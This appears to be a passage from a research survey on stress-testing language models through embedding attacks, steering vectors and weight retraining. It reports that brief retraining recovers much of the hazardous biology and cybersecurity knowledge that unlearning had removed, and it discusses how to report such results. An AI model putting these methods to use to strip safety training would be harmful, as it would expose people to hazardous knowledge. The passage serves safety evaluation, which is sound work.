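Attacks that are impossible through a text interface can still help developers test a model. Text is a special case of free vectors, so if no free vectors can push a model into a harmful reply, no text of the same length can either. Searching over free vectors is also much faster than searching over tokens. However, a failed search is some evidence of safety but not proof, because the optimiser may have missed a solution.

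This reasoning does not extend to a single steering vector. Someone who can set every residual stream at a layer can reproduce any activations that text produces there, but someone who can only add one fixed direction can reproduce few of them. A model could resist that direction and still be vulnerable to a prompt that acts through other features, so developers can't conclude from a failed steering attack that text attacks would also fail.

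Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, propose embedding attacks on models whose weights are public. Their attack pushes the model to begin a compliant reply, which it then tends to continue. They consider such attacks considerably more powerful than text attacks and question whether developers can protect open models against them at all. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn et al., 2024) applies embedding attacks to unlearning as well as safety training. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, so an attack that recovers the knowledge shows that the model still had it.

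Changing the weights is another way to test this. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them for up to 20 steps on two of the forgotten examples. On average, retraining closed 74.7 percent of the gap in test scores between the unlearned model and the original. When the unlearning included latent adversarial training, retraining closed 59.9 percent. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it this way, so a developer who tests only with prompts would badly underestimate what users can get from it.

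Mishra and colleagues describe a similar argument by Che et al. (2025), who treat text-based tests as a lower bound and change activations and weights to expose failures more reliably. If a model's weights are open, attackers could realistically make the same changes.

The same results mean something different for a text-only service, whose users cannot steer the model. Hu and colleagues count a request as broken if any of their five text attacks succeeds, which is reasonable when an attacker can try all five. If steering were added to that count, the Llama model with latent adversarial training would appear to fail on at least 91 percent of Mishra and colleagues' requests, even for users who can only type. Leaving steering out would hide a serious weakness from anyone deciding whether to release the weights. Reporting the figures separately, as Mishra and colleagues propose, lets readers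 use the ones that match an attacker's access.
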